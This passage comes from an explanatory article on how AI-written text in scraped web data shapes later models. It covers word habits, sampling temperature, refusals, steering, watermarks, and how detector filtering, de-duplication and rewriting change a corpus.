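Almost all of the increase in the listed words came in the first year, while em dashes became more common later. A model trained on the 2026 pages would therefore learn a different mix of habits from one trained on the 2024 pages. The counts don't show how much of the change came directly from AI, because people may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots and the kinds of page in the sample may have changed. But a student model learns from the frequencies in its corpus regardless of what caused them.

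The effects of low temperatures should partly add up across providers. A low temperature makes a model's likely words more common, so the effects reinforce each other only where the models agree on which words are likely. This source of narrowing may matter less if more providers fix the temperature at 1, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 nano.

Refusals could accumulate in scraped text if many chatbots decline the same questions in similar words. But people who publish AI text usually want an article or an answer, so they have little reason to publish a refusal. The refusals that reach the web may come mainly from collections of chatbot conversations and from articles about what chatbots won't do. Scraped text could therefore contain far fewer refusals than chatbots produce, even if it contains plenty of their other answers.

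How much steering carries over through scraped text depends on whether readers can see its effects. If several providers steer their models towards cheerfulness, cheerful wording will accumulate like any other shared habit. Steering's hidden effects are tied to one model's internal workings, and in the experiments with numbers, such patterns passed only weakly between models with different starting weights. Vectors from unrelated models shouldn't combine into one stronger hidden pattern, and a scraped corpus contains only a little text from each model.

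### What filters and rewriting change

A developer could run a detector over the corpus and delete whatever it flags. The table applies Open Pangram's measured errors to 1,000 pages of each kind, assuming that it catches 72.5% of pages with AI text:

| Pages | With AI text | AI pages removed | Human pages removed | AI share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 328 | 238 | 30 | 12% |
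| English and another language | 202 | 146 | 227 | 9% |

The filter removes most of the AI text among English-only pages while deleting few human pages, but among bilingual pages it deletes more human pages than AI pages. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster on particular websites, so the filter could delete some human-written sites almost completely. The clustering may occur because the detector reacts to a site's template.

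Filtering would also affect some distortions more than others. Tools such as Open Pangram detect patterns common in AI writing, so the AI pages they miss probably have fewer of the usual phrases. A watermark under a secret key doesn't produce such phrases, and there is no obvious reason such a detector would remove watermarked pages first. A filtered corpus could have far fewer em dashes and still contain over a quarter of each provider's watermarked text.

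Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to judge a whole corpus, or a section of one, instead of single pages. It measures three things: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. AI text tends to have fewer rare sequences, and the models tend to disagree less about it. If $f$ is the list of three measurements, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their average and covariance in text from before AI writing was common, the score is

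$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Each section's score is its distance from normal human text, measured relative to how much human text usually varies. Dividing by the covariance also prevents two correlated measurements from counting twice. The developer removes the sections with the highest scores until the rest of the corpus looks normal.

SynthSentry ranked test corpora by how much AI text they contained, and did nearly as well on text from model families that were new to it. False alarms were four times as frequent as intended until the researchers set the threshold on a separate sample of human text, which brought them close to the target. They could not show that removing AI text helps a student model, because the AI text had not measurably harmed accuracy in their small fine-tuning test. Removing more text than was synthetic risked making the student worse. The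 tests covered only English and did not look for watermarks. SynthSentry might detect the narrowing that comes from a low temperature, but it cannot detect a watermark that leaves vocabulary and predictability almost unchanged.

A provider can use its key to recognise its own watermarked text and exclude it from its next model's training data. Fernandez and colleagues trace watermarks for machine-generated text back to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to keep its own translations out of future training data. Competitors don't have the key, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their detectors, so a provider's watermark is more likely to end up in other companies' models than in its own.

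De-duplication, which removes repeated text, has a less predictable effect and could raise or lower the share of AI text. If hundreds of websites copy the same AI article, the corpus keeps one copy, so each distortion in it counts only once. But a chatbot that answers the same question a thousand times usually words each answer differently. Software that looks for exact or near-exact copies would keep most of these answers, along with the patterns they share. It might also remove copies of human text that many sites quote, such as licences and news reports.

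Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. A complete rewrite removes any watermark in the original wording, as Anthropic acknowledges for Claude's, but it introduces the rewriting model's own distortions. If that model runs at a low temperature, favours certain phrases or adds a watermark, the effects appear in every page it rewrites, including pages written by people. Fernandez and colleagues tested rewriting as a deliberate way to watermark existing text. It worked well on books and Wikipedia articles, but not on code.

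If the developer used one model to rewrite the whole hypothetical corpus, this would remove the watermark from the 3% of the text that carried it but spread that model's habits through all of the text. Training on the result would be close to distilling that model, even if people had written most of the original pages.
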